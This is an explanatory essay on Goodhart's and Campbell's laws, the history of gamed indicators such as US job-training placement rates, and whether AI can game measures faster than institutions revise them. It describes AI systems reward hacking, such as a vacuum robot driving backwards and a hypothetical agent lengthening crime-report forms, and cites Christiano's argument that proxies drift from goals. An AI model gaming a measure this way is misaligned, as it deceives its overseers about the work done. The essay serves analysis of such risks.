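# Whether AI can game social indicators faster than institutions can revise them

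## Social indicators, gaming and the dispute about AI

A social indicator is a number that stands for a social condition or the performance of a public service, such as a test score, a hospital waiting time or an employment rate. Governments rely on indicators because they cannot directly observe learning or health across millions of people. When a government attaches money, rank, penalties or reputation to an indicator, the indicator becomes a target. The condition the indicator should track is the underlying goal, and the person, office or firm whose results it reflects is the measured party.

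A measured party can raise its score by advancing the underlying goal or by gaming the indicator, which means raising the number without a matching gain in the goal. Gaming need not break any rule, and much of it uses loopholes, which are ways to satisfy a rule or measure as written while defeating its purpose. The reviser is the institution with the power to change or replace the indicator, such as a ministry or an exam board. A revision is a change the reviser makes to an indicator's definition, data source or use because the number no longer tracks the goal.

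Institutions have long revised social indicators in response to gaming, and the people and organizations being measured have then found new ways to game them. The dispute is over whether AI breaks this pattern by letting those being measured find and exploit gaps faster than institutions can close them.

### Goodhart and Campbell

In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each tended to choose the measure of money that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown looked worst for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, said that a steady relationship found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In *Goodhart's law* (2018),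 he described the remark as a humorous throwaway line that rested on limited observation and no deeper theory.

Goodhart (2014), in *Competition and Credit Control*, describes one such failure. In 1971 Britain removed its ceilings on bank lending and ended the cartel that had fixed banks' interest rates. Banks then bid up the rates they paid on deposits while keeping loans cheap, so that at times a company could profit by borrowing money and depositing it again. This borrowing added to M3, a broad measure of the money supply, which grew at an annual rate of almost 30 percent over six months of 1973. Goodhart judged much of that growth artificial, with little meaning for the real economy. M3 became a less reliable indicator because incentives had changed, and this did not require anyone to deceive the Bank of England. That fits the argument in *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) that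 a regularity can be genuine and still depend on the institutions of the period that produced the data.

The best-known version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, traces this wording, which is not Goodhart's own, to Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article on audit in British universities. It omits Goodhart's observation that authorities want to show they have met the targets they set. They may therefore hold back when they see someone manipulating the result, and may be reluctant to revise the measure.

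The American psychologist Donald Campbell came to the problem from evaluating social programmes. *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976), a paper first given in Hungary in 1974, sets out two "pessimistic laws", as Campbell called them. The more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more apt the indicator will be "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

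Campbell took the evidence for this seriously while admitting that it was mostly anecdotal. In Chicago, according to Campbell (2011), a journal reprint of the paper, the vote had elaborate safeguards and the census had very few, yet people trusted the census more. Campbell thought they were right to, because votes decided jobs and money, while census counts had until recently decided very little. Police departments under pressure over their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved, sometimes put off recording a complaint until they had solved it. They also rewarded burglars with lighter punishment for confessing to old cases, and the researcher Jerome Skolnick believed that many of these confessions were false. When employment offices rated staff by the number of people they placed in work, staff concentrated on the easiest cases. An unrecorded complaint mainly distorts the statistic,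 but a false confession or a neglected job-seeker damages the service itself. Campbell's second law adds this damage to Goodhart's remark.

### Four ways a measure and its goal come apart

Neither statement explains the mechanism. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four.

- Regressional: choosing high scores also chooses whatever luck or error is in the scores. The school with this year's best exam results is probably a good school that also had a good year.
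- Extremal: pushing a measure to unusual values carries it into a region where the old relationship fails. A wind gauge may read too low in winds beyond its design limit.
- Causal: acting on the system changes the relationship that made the measure informative. Enough windmills on a windy site will alter the wind.
- Adversarial: someone with different aims exploits the measure. In a perhaps legendary case from colonial India, officials paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

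In a simple model of the regressional kind, the measure M equals the goal G plus random noise. If the goal and the noise both follow a bell curve and vary by the same amount from school to school, a school that scores ten points above average on M is expected to be only five points above average on G. A better measure shrinks this gap, but no revision can remove it completely while the measure remains inexact.

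Gaming is the adversarial kind, and it can work through any of the others. A measured party can exploit noise, push a score into an unusual range or tamper with what causes a reading. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that the damage depends on how much optimization power is applied to the measure, meaning how widely and effectively an agent can search for actions that raise the score. They consider the subject especially critical for AI because AI supplies more of that power.

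### An example: 500 clinics

Suppose a health ministry funds 500 clinics and bases part of each clinic's payment on the share of its patients with high blood pressure whose recorded systolic (upper) reading is below 145 mmHg. (All the numbers here are invented.) One clinic has 1,000 such patients, and 600 of them meet the target. The clinic can raise this share in several ways.

| What the clinic does | Recorded share | Patients whose blood pressure improves |
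|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 60% | 0 |
| Calls back patients on the wrong drugs and changes their treatment | 65% | 50 |
| Repeats high readings and keeps the lowest | 63.6% | 0 |
| Takes 100 difficult patients off the list | 66.7% | 0 |
| Rounds readings of 145 to 149 down to 140 | 64% | 0 |

Repeating the reading works because blood pressure varies from one minute to the next. Suppose each of 100 patients has readings that average 149, with a standard deviation of 8. A single reading is below 145 about 31 percent of the time, while the lowest of three independent readings is below 145 about 67 percent of the time. The clinic therefore records about 36 more successes without any change in the patients' health. Excluding patients raises the pass rate by shrinking the denominator, so that 600 passes are counted out of 900 patients instead of 1,000. Rounding helps with the 40 patients in this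 clinic whose readings fall just over the line.

Excluding difficult patients raises the score more than real improvement does, and it costs less. It may also do harm if the excluded patients stop getting care.

Each trick interferes with a different step in the measurement chain that turns an event into a published number: observing, recording, classifying, adding up and interpreting. Repeated readings interfere with observing, rounding with recording, and exclusion with classifying, since someone has to decide who counts as an eligible patient. The ministry sees only the final shares. It cannot simply ban the practices, because a second reading is good medicine if the clinic averages the two, and some patients are too frail for the drugs.

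### Three ways AI can act on an indicator

The party being measured can use AI as a tool. For example, a clinic manager might give a model the payment rules and ask how to raise the clinic's score. The model's suggestions may include both better treatment and quietly excluding some patients, and the manager still chooses among them. Bruce Schneier's *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), an essay for Harvard's Belfer Center, describes a similar case, in which a person feeds a model the world's tax codes to find profitable loopholes.

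AI can also act as an agent, as when the clinic hands over appointments, reminders and patient lists to software instructed to maximise the recorded share. The agent could then exclude patients without anyone having thought of doing so. Schneier, a security researcher, recalls a programmer who rewarded a robot vacuum cleaner for not hitting its bumper sensors; it learned to drive backwards, because there were no sensors on the back. Schneier considers such unintended exploitation more dangerous than deliberate exploitation, because people might never learn about it.

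The remaining way AI can come to game an indicator is through training. Suppose a developer trains a model to advise clinics, using past cases and rewarding whatever advice preceded a passing reading. If clinics that took a third reading passed more often, the model will learn to recommend third readings. This can happen even if a nurse's instructions to the model don't mention the indicator and the developer has no stake in any clinic's payment. Schneier similarly says that no one programmed recommendation engines to push extreme content, and that they drifted towards it because it raised engagement.

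The difference affects what evidence an inspector can find. If someone used AI as a tool, their request may be on file. An agent leaves a log of its actions, if someone has kept it. With a trained model, the gaming may show up only as a pattern across thousands of recommendations that are each defensible on their own.

### The dispute

Whether institutions can revise an indicator fast enough depends on two durations. Gaming time runs from the indicator's adoption until gaming has made it uninformative. Revision time runs from one version to the next, and includes detecting the problem, deciding what to do and adopting the change. If clinics need three years to make the blood-pressure measure uninformative and the ministry introduces a new version every two, the measure stays useful, if imperfect. If AI cuts the three years to three months and the ministry still takes two years, the ministry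 is paying clinics on an uninformative measure for 21 months out of every 24.

The best-known argument that people will fall behind comes from *What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. It starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing reported crimes, and goals that are hard to measure, such as preventing crime. Trial and error works well when every attempt can be scored. Machine learning lets people try a huge number of strategies, so it widens the existing advantage of easily measured goals. Christiano predicts that people will try to harness this by building proxies for what they care about, and that over time the proxies will diverge from the goals.

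Christiano expects this to happen gradually. "For a while", people will recognise the failures, improve the proxies and add ad hoc restrictions. Then the system will become too complex for people to repair by reasoning about it directly. They will have to repair it by trial and error, which means they too will pursue something easily measured. Eventually, the combined effect of millions of optimizers, each pursuing a simple goal, will work against large attempts at a fix.

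The argument depends on society moving from the first stage to the next, but Christiano gives no date for this transition and no test of whether a society has reached it. The scenario is also conditional. In the comments on the post, Christiano said the median outcome was that people solve intent alignment (roughly, the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what their operators want) well enough to avoid catastrophe.

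Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, suggests several reasons why people might keep using a proxy they can see has failed. The most relevant here is a collective action problem. A police chief may know that reported crime is a bad target, but dropping it would make that one department look worse and put the chief's career at risk. Clarke also argues that people who tamper with figures tend to get caught, as happened with CompStat, the New York police's crime-tracking system, and that tampering by a machine-learning system might be harder to catch. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, disagreed in a comment, saying that such systems are easier to inspect than human brains, although one system that replaced an entire institution would probably be harder to inspect than the institution had been.

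Schneier raises a similar worry without relying on a theory of society's long-run trajectory. He defines a hack as something that follows a system's rules but subverts their intent in a way the designers did not anticipate. Finding one has always taken expertise, time, creativity and luck. Schneier argues that AI will change the speed, scale and scope of hacking, and that AI systems will consider types of solution that people would not, along paths too complex for a person to hold in mind. Societies' ways of dealing with hacks reflect the pace of human hackers. When Congress capped a property-tax deduction in 2017 and taxpayers tried to prepay the next year's bill, the tax authority ruled on the trick before the year ended. A loophole that needs new legislation can last for years, and no existing body could handle hundreds of them at once. Schneier expected ambiguity to protect most human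 systems in the near term, because an AI system would need the rules to be formally specified. That judgement predates models that can work from rules in ordinary prose. He also expects defence to prevail in the end.

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), argues that institutions have stayed roughly in line with human interests only because they needed humans to take part, and that this need weakens as machines become more competitive than people in almost every role. This can happen without any AI system seeking power. Kulveit and colleagues write about whole societies, so applying their claim to an indicator requires a short inference. The ministry has always depended on nurses who might refuse to understate a reading and clerks who might report a falsified list. If clinics replace those people with software that raises the score, the ministry loses a check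 that was never written into the payment rules. The broader thesis is contested. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios, particularly their shared assumption that technological progress will continue without interruption.

These arguments contain four claims about AI and indicators, each of which could be true or false independently of the others. The claims are that AI is better at searching for gaps, that it acts faster, that many measured parties will rely on the same models and so behave alike, and that it will produce more of the data behind the indicators.

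Sceptics answer that indicators have always been open to gaming and institutions have always revised them. When a new optimization method produces absurd results, people notice and either change the problem or stop using the method there. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a post by the LessWrong user Grue_Slinky, gives the example of George Dantzig, who invented a standard method of linear optimization in the 1940s and later used it to plan a diet. The first solution included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig removed vinegar from the list of foods and got 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more rounds he gave up and ate sensibly. Computers went on to optimize many things, but people kept caring about what computers could not count. Grue_Slinky also saw no particular evidence, at the end of the 2010s, that Christiano's process had begun.

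One reply to the post was that Dantzig's program only made recommendations, so exploring its mistakes was practically free of risk, whereas a system with some autonomy can act before anyone has reviewed its plan. A sceptical commenter on Christiano's post gave an example closer to public indicators. An AI system told to reduce crime rates might lengthen the crime report form so that fewer people complete it. Officials would quickly notice and patch the system, and it would take many such patches before the system found a method that people missed. The sceptic finds this reassuring because every patch gives officials experience and a reason for distrust. But patching also removes the most visible tricks first, so the outcome depends on whether officials get better at detection faster than the remaining tricks get harder to detect.

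## How institutions have revised gamed indicators

For about twenty years the US Department of Labor judged local job-training centres by their results. The centres found ways to improve their results on paper, the department changed the rules, and the centres adjusted again. Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Making Government Accountable*, traced this history and concluded that the department had learned from experience and that its indicators had improved. Sceptics who say that institutions have always adapted have this kind of record in mind, and researchers have studied few others as closely.

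An institution adopts an indicator, and the parties being measured learn which actions move it. Someone detects the gaming, the institution redesigns the indicator, and new gaming begins. Courty and Marschke argue that this cycle occurs because managers who run a programme every day become experts in what moves its numbers, while the officials who design the indicators work far from daily operations and cannot foresee every response. A trial run doesn't solve this, because an indicator may follow the underlying goal closely only until someone has a reason to game it. The institution therefore has to attach money to the indicator and see how people respond. On this view, repeated revision is how a competent institution finds a usable indicator.

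Institutions can be slow to notice problems with their indicators simply because their attention is elsewhere. Martínez-Moyano and Marschke's *Exploring Change in Organizational Rule Systems* describes how officials spent the first two years of the job-training programme looking for better indicators. They kept using the old ones in the meantime but, because they were focused on the replacements, did not immediately see the problems the old ones were causing.

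### Paying job-training centres by results

The Job Training Partnership Act of 1982 gave more than 620 local centres wide freedom to decide whom to admit and how to train them. The programme had a budget of nearly $4 billion and served almost a million people a year, according to Martínez-Moyano and Marschke. The government set targets for the centres instead of regulating them in detail. Barnow and Smith (2004), in *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs*, report that the government set aside 6 percent of the budget to reward centres that did well and to give technical help to those that did not. The rewards were added to the centres' budgets, not to anyone's pay.

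The underlying goal was to raise what poor people could earn over the rest of their working lives. For one trainee, the gain is Y₁ − Y₀, where Y₁ is what she earns after training and Y₀ is what she would have earned without it. A centre can find out Y₁, but nobody can observe Y₀ because she took the training.

In an invented example, one trainee earns $20,000 after a training programme and would have earned $19,000 without it, while another earns $12,000 and would have earned $7,000. An indicator based on earnings after the programme (Y₁) ranks the first trainee as the greater success, although the programme raised the second trainee's earnings by five times as much.

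Researchers can estimate Y₀ with an experiment, and the department paid for one. At 16 of the centres, evaluators randomly chose which accepted applicants could enrol and which the centres had to turn away for eighteen months. The difference between the two groups' later earnings gives the effect of training. The evaluation took seven years and, by one estimate that Courty and Marschke cite, cost over $21 million. It covered trainees from the late 1980s, and a detailed account of the results appeared in 1994. By then the department had dropped the main indicators it was using when those trainees enrolled.

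An accurate measure on that timetable cannot help decide next year's budgets. The department therefore chose indicators it could collect quickly, mainly the share of trainees who had a job on the day their centre closed their case, and the wages they earned. It tried to correct for luck and circumstance by giving each centre its own target, based partly on local unemployment and the kind of people it served.

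### The date on which a case closed

Under the programme that came before the 1982 Act, centres could choose when to close a case. This made sense because training has no natural end. Someone who finishes one course may need another, and staff learn what a trainee needs as they go. But centres could also keep failures out of the statistics by leaving a case open when the trainee had no job. Federal monitors and auditors found some cases still open two or three years after the trainee's last contact with a programme.

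The department responded by requiring centres under the 1982 Act to close the case of anyone who had received no training services for 90 days. This cut the period available for gaming from years to three months, and centres then used the full three months.

Courty and Marschke could see this by comparing the day training ended with the day the centre closed the case. On average, centres closed cases immediately when the trainee already had a job at the end of training, because she might lose it if they waited. When a trainee found a job during the next 90 days, the centre closed the case as soon as she started. The remaining cases stayed open until the last permitted day. If centres had had to report on the day training ended, their employment rate would have been about 20 percent lower, at 47 percent instead of 58 percent.

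Caseworkers who wanted to give people longer to find work might have produced the same pattern, but that motive makes it harder to explain what happened at the end of the financial year. By then, a centre usually had some unemployed people who had finished training but whose 90 days had not run out, and it could choose which year's results to count them in.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a centre's target is to have jobs for 64 percent of the people whose cases it closes. It has closed 200 cases this year, 136 of them for people with jobs, so its rate is 68 percent. Another 30 unemployed people are waiting to have their cases closed. If the centre closes all 30, its rate falls to 136 out of 230, or 59 percent, and it misses the target. If it closes only 12, its rate is 136 out of 212, just over 64 percent, and it can carry the other 18 into the next year. A centre with 150 successes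 out of 200 can close all 30 and still meet the target. A centre with only 120 will miss the target however many it closes, so it has reason to close all 30 now and keep them out of next year's rate.

The centres behaved much like this, closing the cases of unemployed trainees sooner when the centres' own results for the year were very good or very bad, and keeping them open longer when the results were close to the target. Concern for the trainees does not easily explain this pattern, because their needs did not depend on the centre's score.

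The gaming may also have damaged the training. Courty and Marschke found that earnings gains per trainee were smallest at the centres that timed their closures most, and suggest that this timing took staff away from teaching. But the comparison is not experimental, and badly run centres may have been more inclined to game.

Centres could also manipulate the count through enrolment. Only people who had formally enrolled counted, so a centre could help someone look for work without enrolling them. If the person found a job, the centre quickly enrolled them, recorded a placement and closed the case. Barnow and Smith cite interviews from 12 of the experimental sites with people whom the centres had accepted but never enrolled. Of those interviewed, 53 percent had received some service, most often a referral to an employer who might train them on the job. In 1992 the department ruled that centres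 had to count anyone who received a substantive service, including help with a job search.

### Moving the measurement to three months later

The main redesign came in 1990. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, had reported that the existing indicators encouraged centres to place people in jobs quickly without teaching them anything lasting. The department stopped measuring employment on closing day and instead measured employment and earnings over the following three months. Barnow and Smith date the first of these follow-up indicators to 1988, so the old and new versions were both in use for two years.

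The department also dropped a cost indicator intended to reward efficiency, which divided a centre's spending by the number of people it placed in work. A centre's budget was fixed, so it could improve the ratio only by placing more people, and the cheapest way to do that was to skip long courses. When the department announced the change, it cited evidence that the indicator had held back longer training. Companies that sold classroom training had also lobbied for its removal.

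Follow-up indicators are harder to game by timing, because a centre that chooses when to close a case still cannot control whether an employer will want the trainee thirteen weeks later. It can, however, try to influence the employer. Early in 1994 Courty and Marschke surveyed managers at the centres that had taken part in the experiment. Nine of the eleven administrators who answered the relevant questions said that, after the change, case managers had begun tracking former trainees until the follow-up period ended.

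One centre telephoned people in weeks 2, 6, 10 and 13. Others paid for childcare, transport or work clothes, or urged employers to be patient. All the administrators said they made no contact after the third month. Most were answering from memory. Some of the help they described was plainly useful, since a parent with childcare is more likely to keep a job. But the abrupt stop in week 13 is a sign that the indicator had shaped the help. The researchers think the change may only have moved the centres' attention forward by three months.

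Courty and Marschke propose a different kind of revision, in which the department would check each trainee's employment on a random day within a long window. Centres could not prepare for a date they did not know, so their best strategy would be to help trainees stay in work throughout. Tax authorities choose at random which returns to audit for a similar reason.

The Workforce Investment Act of 1998 replaced the whole programme, and its indicators took effect in July 2000. The Act extended the follow-up period to six months and added surveys of trainees and employers. It also compared trainees' earnings before and after the programme, which gives a centre less credit for admitting people who were already earning well. This comparison is known to overstate the effect of training, because people tend to sign up just after their earnings have fallen, and on average their earnings would have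 recovered somewhat without training.

### Whether the new indicators were better

If the sceptics are right, each version should have tracked the underlying goal better than the last. Courty and Marschke thought the changes looked like improvements, but conceded that the 1998 indicators were too new to judge. A year later, Barnow and Smith called the 1998 system "a step backward".

Barnow and Smith object mainly that the new system dropped the statistical model the old one had used to lower targets for centres that served people with poor prospects. The new system relied on negotiated targets, with no automatic adjustment for the people a centre served. They say a working group of practitioners had advised keeping the model, but states disliked collecting the data for it and officials wanted the new programme to look different from the old. Without the adjustment, centres had more to gain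 from cream-skimming, which means admitting the people most likely to do well whether or not the programme helps them.

An internal Department of Labor study in 2002 reported that states surveyed by the department's Chicago office were registering people at half the old rate. Start-up problems may account for part of the drop, but the study also found local offices reluctant to register people who might hurt their scores. They were especially concerned about the department's new before-and-after earnings indicator, which should have discouraged cream-skimming.

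Evidence of cream-skimming under the earlier Act is more modest. One study of Tennessee estimated that if eligible people had joined at random, 61.6 percent would have found jobs, compared with the 70.7 percent who did. Some of that gap reflects who chose to apply. In Corpus Christi, Texas, the one site with good records on all applicants, staff tended to favour people with worse job prospects, even though the centre's indicators rewarded the opposite. The researchers attributed this to a "social worker mentality". Kulveit and colleagues' argument suggests that institutions could lose this kind of check, where staff care enough about the goal to ignore the score.

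More basically, the indicators may never have tracked the goal well. Barnow and Smith reviewed seven studies that compared the indicators used in training programmes with estimates of the programmes' effects. Only one, of a scheme that trained welfare recipients as home health aides, found a consistently good match between employment indicators and gains in earnings. The others found weak, mixed or negative relationships, or none at all. *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2002) found that the 1982 Act's own indicators were weakly, and sometimes perversely, related to long-run effects. This was true of both the indicators taken on closing day and those taken at the thirteen-week follow-up.

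The home health aide study is the best support for the 1990 revision, because indicators taken three months after the programme did better there than those taken at the end. Waiting six months added little, so the study offers little support for the extension in the 1998 Act. However, all the participants in that scheme received much the same training, unlike those in the national programme.

Centres could therefore report healthy placement rates while the programme did little lasting good. GAO's *Job Training Partnership Act* (1996) found some gains soon after training. But by the fifth year after people applied, GAO's definition of the long term, neither earnings nor employment was significantly higher for participants than for non-participants. Preventing gaming would not have changed this, because an indicator based on Y₁ can be free of manipulation and still be a poor measure of Y₁ −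 Y₀.

### A test for gaming

A weak correlation between an indicator and its goal is not enough on its own to show whether people are gaming the indicator or whether it was poor to begin with. Marschke and Courty (2002), in *Dynamics of Performance Measurement Systems*, suggested looking at how the correlation changes. If it weakens after the institution starts rewarding the indicator, gaming is a likely cause. They tested this on a government organization and found "some evidence" of such a change. In the later version, *A General Test for Distortions in Performance Measures*, Courty and Marschke (2008) point out that an indirect test is necessary because people who game an indicator usually hide it from researchers.

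In the previous section's simple model, the measure M was the goal G plus noise, with equal variation in each, so the correlation between M and G was 1/√2, or about 0.71. Suppose a reward leads some centres to game more than others, and that gaming varies as much as the noise does and is unrelated to how good the centre is. M then has three equal sources of variation, only one of which is the goal, and the correlation falls to 1/√3, or about 0.58. If gaming also takes time away from real work, the correlation falls further, and the highest scorers may be among the worst performers.

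The economists Sloof and van Praag applied the same test to private companies, using economic value added, which is roughly profit minus a charge for the capital used to earn it. They compared firms that adopted it to set pay with firms that did not, so that a general change in the economy would not look like gaming. They too concluded that the measure was distorted and that managers had gamed it.

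The test has two limitations. It needs a trustworthy measure of the goal, which in job training came from the seven-year evaluation. It also detects gaming only when some people game more than others. If every centre inflated its rate by exactly ten points, the correlation would not change and the test would miss the inflation.

### Why indicators wear out

Two more general theories predict the turnover seen in job training, which could otherwise be a special case. In *The Performance Paradox* (1994), the organizational researchers Marshall Meyer and Vipin Gupta argued that performance measures become less informative with use, as scores bunch together until they no longer separate good performers from bad ones. Organizations then replace the measure, usually with one only weakly correlated with it, since a similar measure would be just as uninformative.

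Suppose the share of patients meeting the blood-pressure target once ranged from 50 to 80 percent across the 500 clinics in the example, and every clinic now reports between 95 and 97 percent. In a clinic with 1,000 patients, chance alone typically moves the figure by about 0.6 percentage points in either direction. Most of the remaining differences between clinics are too small for the ministry to interpret, and bonuses based on them would be awarded almost at random.

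Gaming is only one of the reasons Meyer and Gupta gave for this. Scores also converge when everyone really improves, when the worst performers close or leave, and when managers stop reporting differences they find awkward. When a ministry retires its blood-pressure target, the target may have been gamed or met, and the retirement alone does not show which. Retiring an indicator also breaks the data series. Nobody could compare a job-training centre's closing-day employment rate in 1989 with its follow-up rate in 1991 to tell whether the centre had improved.

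The performance paradox mostly reassures the sceptics, because it makes replacing indicators look like routine maintenance. The other theory, of an arms race called the proxy treadmill, is less reassuring. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, which compares failures of measurement in government, biology and neuroscience. The term comes from McCoy and Haig's work on pregnancy. In primates, a mother's body once used a hormone as a sign that an embryo was viable. Embryos evolved to produce an imitation of it, mothers came to require more, and embryos now make enormous quantities.

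The treadmill has three effects. It makes the system unstable, because those being judged keep finding new ways to produce the signal. It raises the level of the signal required, as when grades inflate and employers ask for higher ones. It also leads judges to add criteria, as when universities ask about extracurricular activities once grades no longer distinguish applicants. The job-training programme shows some of this last effect. It began with four main indicators for adults, and its successor had 17 core measures, although these also covered young people and laid-off workers and included the two satisfaction surveys.

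Revising an indicator can also make it easier to game. In 1902 French officials in Hanoi, afraid of plague, paid for dead rats. When the heaps of corpses became a nuisance, they paid for tails instead and opened the scheme to the general public. This made the payments easier to administer, but hunters no longer had to kill the rats. People cut off the tails and let the rats go, perhaps so that they would breed, and some residents began farming them. When the city ended the bounty, the farmers released their worthless rats.

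Uninformative measures can also last a long time. Princeton University tried to stop grade inflation on its own but gave up after other universities did not follow and students ranked it lower. John and colleagues think a poor measure may last in other cases because a better one would cost too much to collect, which was the Department of Labor's position.

They also describe why the arms race might stay within limits. Some signals are impossible to fake because the goal itself produces them, and others stay informative while they inflate because everyone needs more resources to produce more of them. Pressure from a higher level can also limit gaming. A company whose sales staff make thousands of pointless calls to meet a quota will lose money and eventually go bankrupt, so its managers have a reason to fix the quota. This is a serious argument for the sceptics where competition is strong,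 but it is weaker for public services. Each job-training centre was the only one in its district, and a centre that gamed its employment rate received a larger budget.

### Cars, interest rates and business regulation

Three better-known indicators went through the cycle more recently. All three cases ended in public scandal, so the dates are fairly clear, although each start date marks the earliest gaming that later evidence has revealed.

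| Indicator | Gaming under way | Exposed | Replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| European laboratory test of car emissions | Early 2000s; Volkswagen's test-detecting software from about 2008 | 2011 to 2015 | 2017 to 2019 |
| LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate | By 2005 | Press doubts in 2008; first large settlement in 2012 | 2021 to 2023 |
| The World Bank's Doing Business index | Altered data by 2017 | 2020 to 2021 | Ended in 2021; successor published in 2024 |

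The European emissions test ran every car through the same short sequence of speeds in a laboratory, and manufacturers tuned their cars for it. According to the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, the gap between official and real-world carbon dioxide emissions widened from about 9 percent in 2001 to about 42 percent in 2015. Much of the increase came from legal choices, such as which tyres to fit for the test.

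Volkswagen installed software that recognized when a diesel car was being tested and only then turned its pollution controls fully on. The European Commission's research centre had reported in 2011 that diesel cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road than the limits allowed. The cause became public in September 2015, when the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of cheating.

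A more realistic laboratory test and a separate road test began to apply to new models in 2017, within two years of the scandal, but officials had been working on both well before it. The new laboratory test almost immediately gave manufacturers an incentive to report emissions that were too high, because the European Union had planned to set its carbon dioxide targets for 2025 and 2030 as percentage cuts from a 2021 baseline. A higher baseline would make those targets easier to meet. In 2018 the Commission found signs that manufacturers were inflating their figures and changed how it would calculate the baseline. Officials detected the problem early because they were looking for it, and they fixed it before 2021.

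LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was supposed to show what large banks paid to borrow from each other. It set the interest on contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. Each day a panel of banks estimated the rate at which they could borrow, and the compilers discarded the highest and lowest quarter of the estimates and averaged the rest. This protected against a single extreme estimate, but several banks, or one bank changing its figure slightly, could still shift the average. Traders asked colleagues to submit figures that suited their bets. During the financial crisis, some banks also reported low figures to avoid looking weak.

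The press questioned LIBOR in 2008, and in 2012 Barclays paid about $450 million to settle with American and British authorities. Regulators first tightened supervision of the existing rate. Most versions of LIBOR ended only at the close of 2021, and the main dollar versions in June 2023. The dollar replacement is based on actual overnight loans, which are much harder to fake than the opinions behind LIBOR. Those loans are backed by US government debt, so the new rate carries little information about how risky the banks are, and the change solved the gaming problem partly by giving up on measuring what LIBOR was meant to report.

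The Doing Business index ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company. Governments cared a great deal about the ranking, and in 2012 Vladimir Putin decreed that Russia should rise from 120th place to 20th by 2018. A country could climb by changing its rules on paper, even if little changed for businesses. In 2015 the economists Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett compared the index with surveys of firms and found that the official time needed for a permit was a poor guide to how long firms said they had waited.

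The index ended because of a different failure. The World Bank paused it in 2020 after staff reported irregularities in the data. The following year, the law firm WilmerHale concluded that Bank staff had altered China's figures under pressure from senior leaders, raising the country from 85th to 78th in the 2018 edition. The Bank's chief executive at the time of the changes rejected the findings about her role. The Bank abolished the index in September 2021 and published the first edition of its successor, covering 50 economies, three years later. The five-step cycle does not account for this kind of tampering inside the institution that revises the indicator.

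### What the record leaves out

These histories include only gaming that someone noticed, because unnoticed gaming has no date of exposure and leads to no revision. If measured parties game ten indicators and officials detect and repair four, a historian who collects the known cases will find a perfect record of repair, although six indicators are still misleading. There is no good estimate of how much gaming actually goes undetected.

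Gaming can easily go unnoticed, as the job training case shows. Researchers published their first measurements of the closing-date gaming in the mid-1990s, several years after the department had dropped the indicator. They could measure it only because the experiment had recorded both when training ended and when the centre closed the case. The department said it made the 1990 change because the old indicators discouraged serious training, and it is unclear whether it also meant to stop the timing tricks. The revision may have reduced gaming that the department did not fully know about, so it is weaker evidence that the department learned from the gaming than the order of events suggests.

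Courty and Marschke chose a few prominent changes to study and acknowledge that political priorities, lobbying or chance could have caused them, although they found no evidence for those explanations. The classroom trainers' campaign against the cost indicator shows that a change can have more than one cause. Some institutions also leave a failed indicator in place because replacing it would be embarrassing or expensive, and researchers study those decisions less than they study reforms.

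Whether an indicator gets replaced is also a poor guide to whether it works. The follow-up indicators remained largely unchanged for about ten years, but the experimental evidence showed no relation between them and what the programme achieved. An indicator can last because it is good, because nobody has checked it, or because the people it measures have grown comfortable with it.

The history supports a narrower version of the sceptics' claim. Institutions blocked particular tricks once they knew about them. After the 90-day rule, nobody could keep a job-training case open for three years, and a trader can no longer move a dollar benchmark by sending a colleague a favourable estimate. Detection usually depended on a second source of information that the measured party did not control, such as auditors' visits to the centres or emissions readings taken on the road.

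Gaming also took a lot of work in most of these cases. Staff at the training centres had to watch the calendar, telephone former trainees and plead with employers, and the centres that put the most into timing their results appear to have had less left for training. This work limited how many tricks a centre could try and how quickly it could perfect them. The department's limited record of keeping up comes from a period when it faced a few hundred offices working with telephones and paper files.

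## Optimization power: how stronger search finds gaps in a measure

Staff time limited how much the job-training centres could game their measures, and software that can propose and compare thousands of actions loosens that limit. But anyone being measured can use the added optimization power for real work as well as gaming, so it is not obvious that the underlying goal suffers.

### Effort moves to what the measure counts

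In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that when a job includes several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them, rewarding the measured tasks draws effort away from the others. A school that earns money for reading scores will spend less time on music, even if every teacher is honest and the reading test is accurate.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, applied this result to AI agents. Reward hacking is the AI field's term for scoring well without doing what the designer wanted. In their model, an agent's work has many aspects, and the evaluator checks only some. Coverage is the share it checks. The model also needs four quantities, given here for a health ministry and a clinic:

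- w is the value the ministry places on a task.
- r is the weight the reward places on it, which is zero for an unmeasured task.
- λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, is how far the reward drives the clinic's behaviour. The remainder, 1 − λ, follows the ministry's own values.
- B is the budget, meaning all the effort the clinic has to spend.

The clinic then behaves as if a measured task were worth λr + (1 − λ)w and an unmeasured task (1 − λ)w. Wang and Huang prove that if each task has diminishing returns, any λ above zero moves effort away from the best split and lowers the total value of the work.

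Suppose the clinic has two equally valuable tasks, controlling blood pressure and spotting early signs of depression, so w is 1 for both. The ministry measures only blood pressure and rewards it with weight 1. The output of each task is the square root of the effort spent on it, and the clinic's total effort is limited to 1. The ministry would like the clinic to split its effort evenly, which produces √0.5, or about 0.71, on each task and about 1.41 in total.

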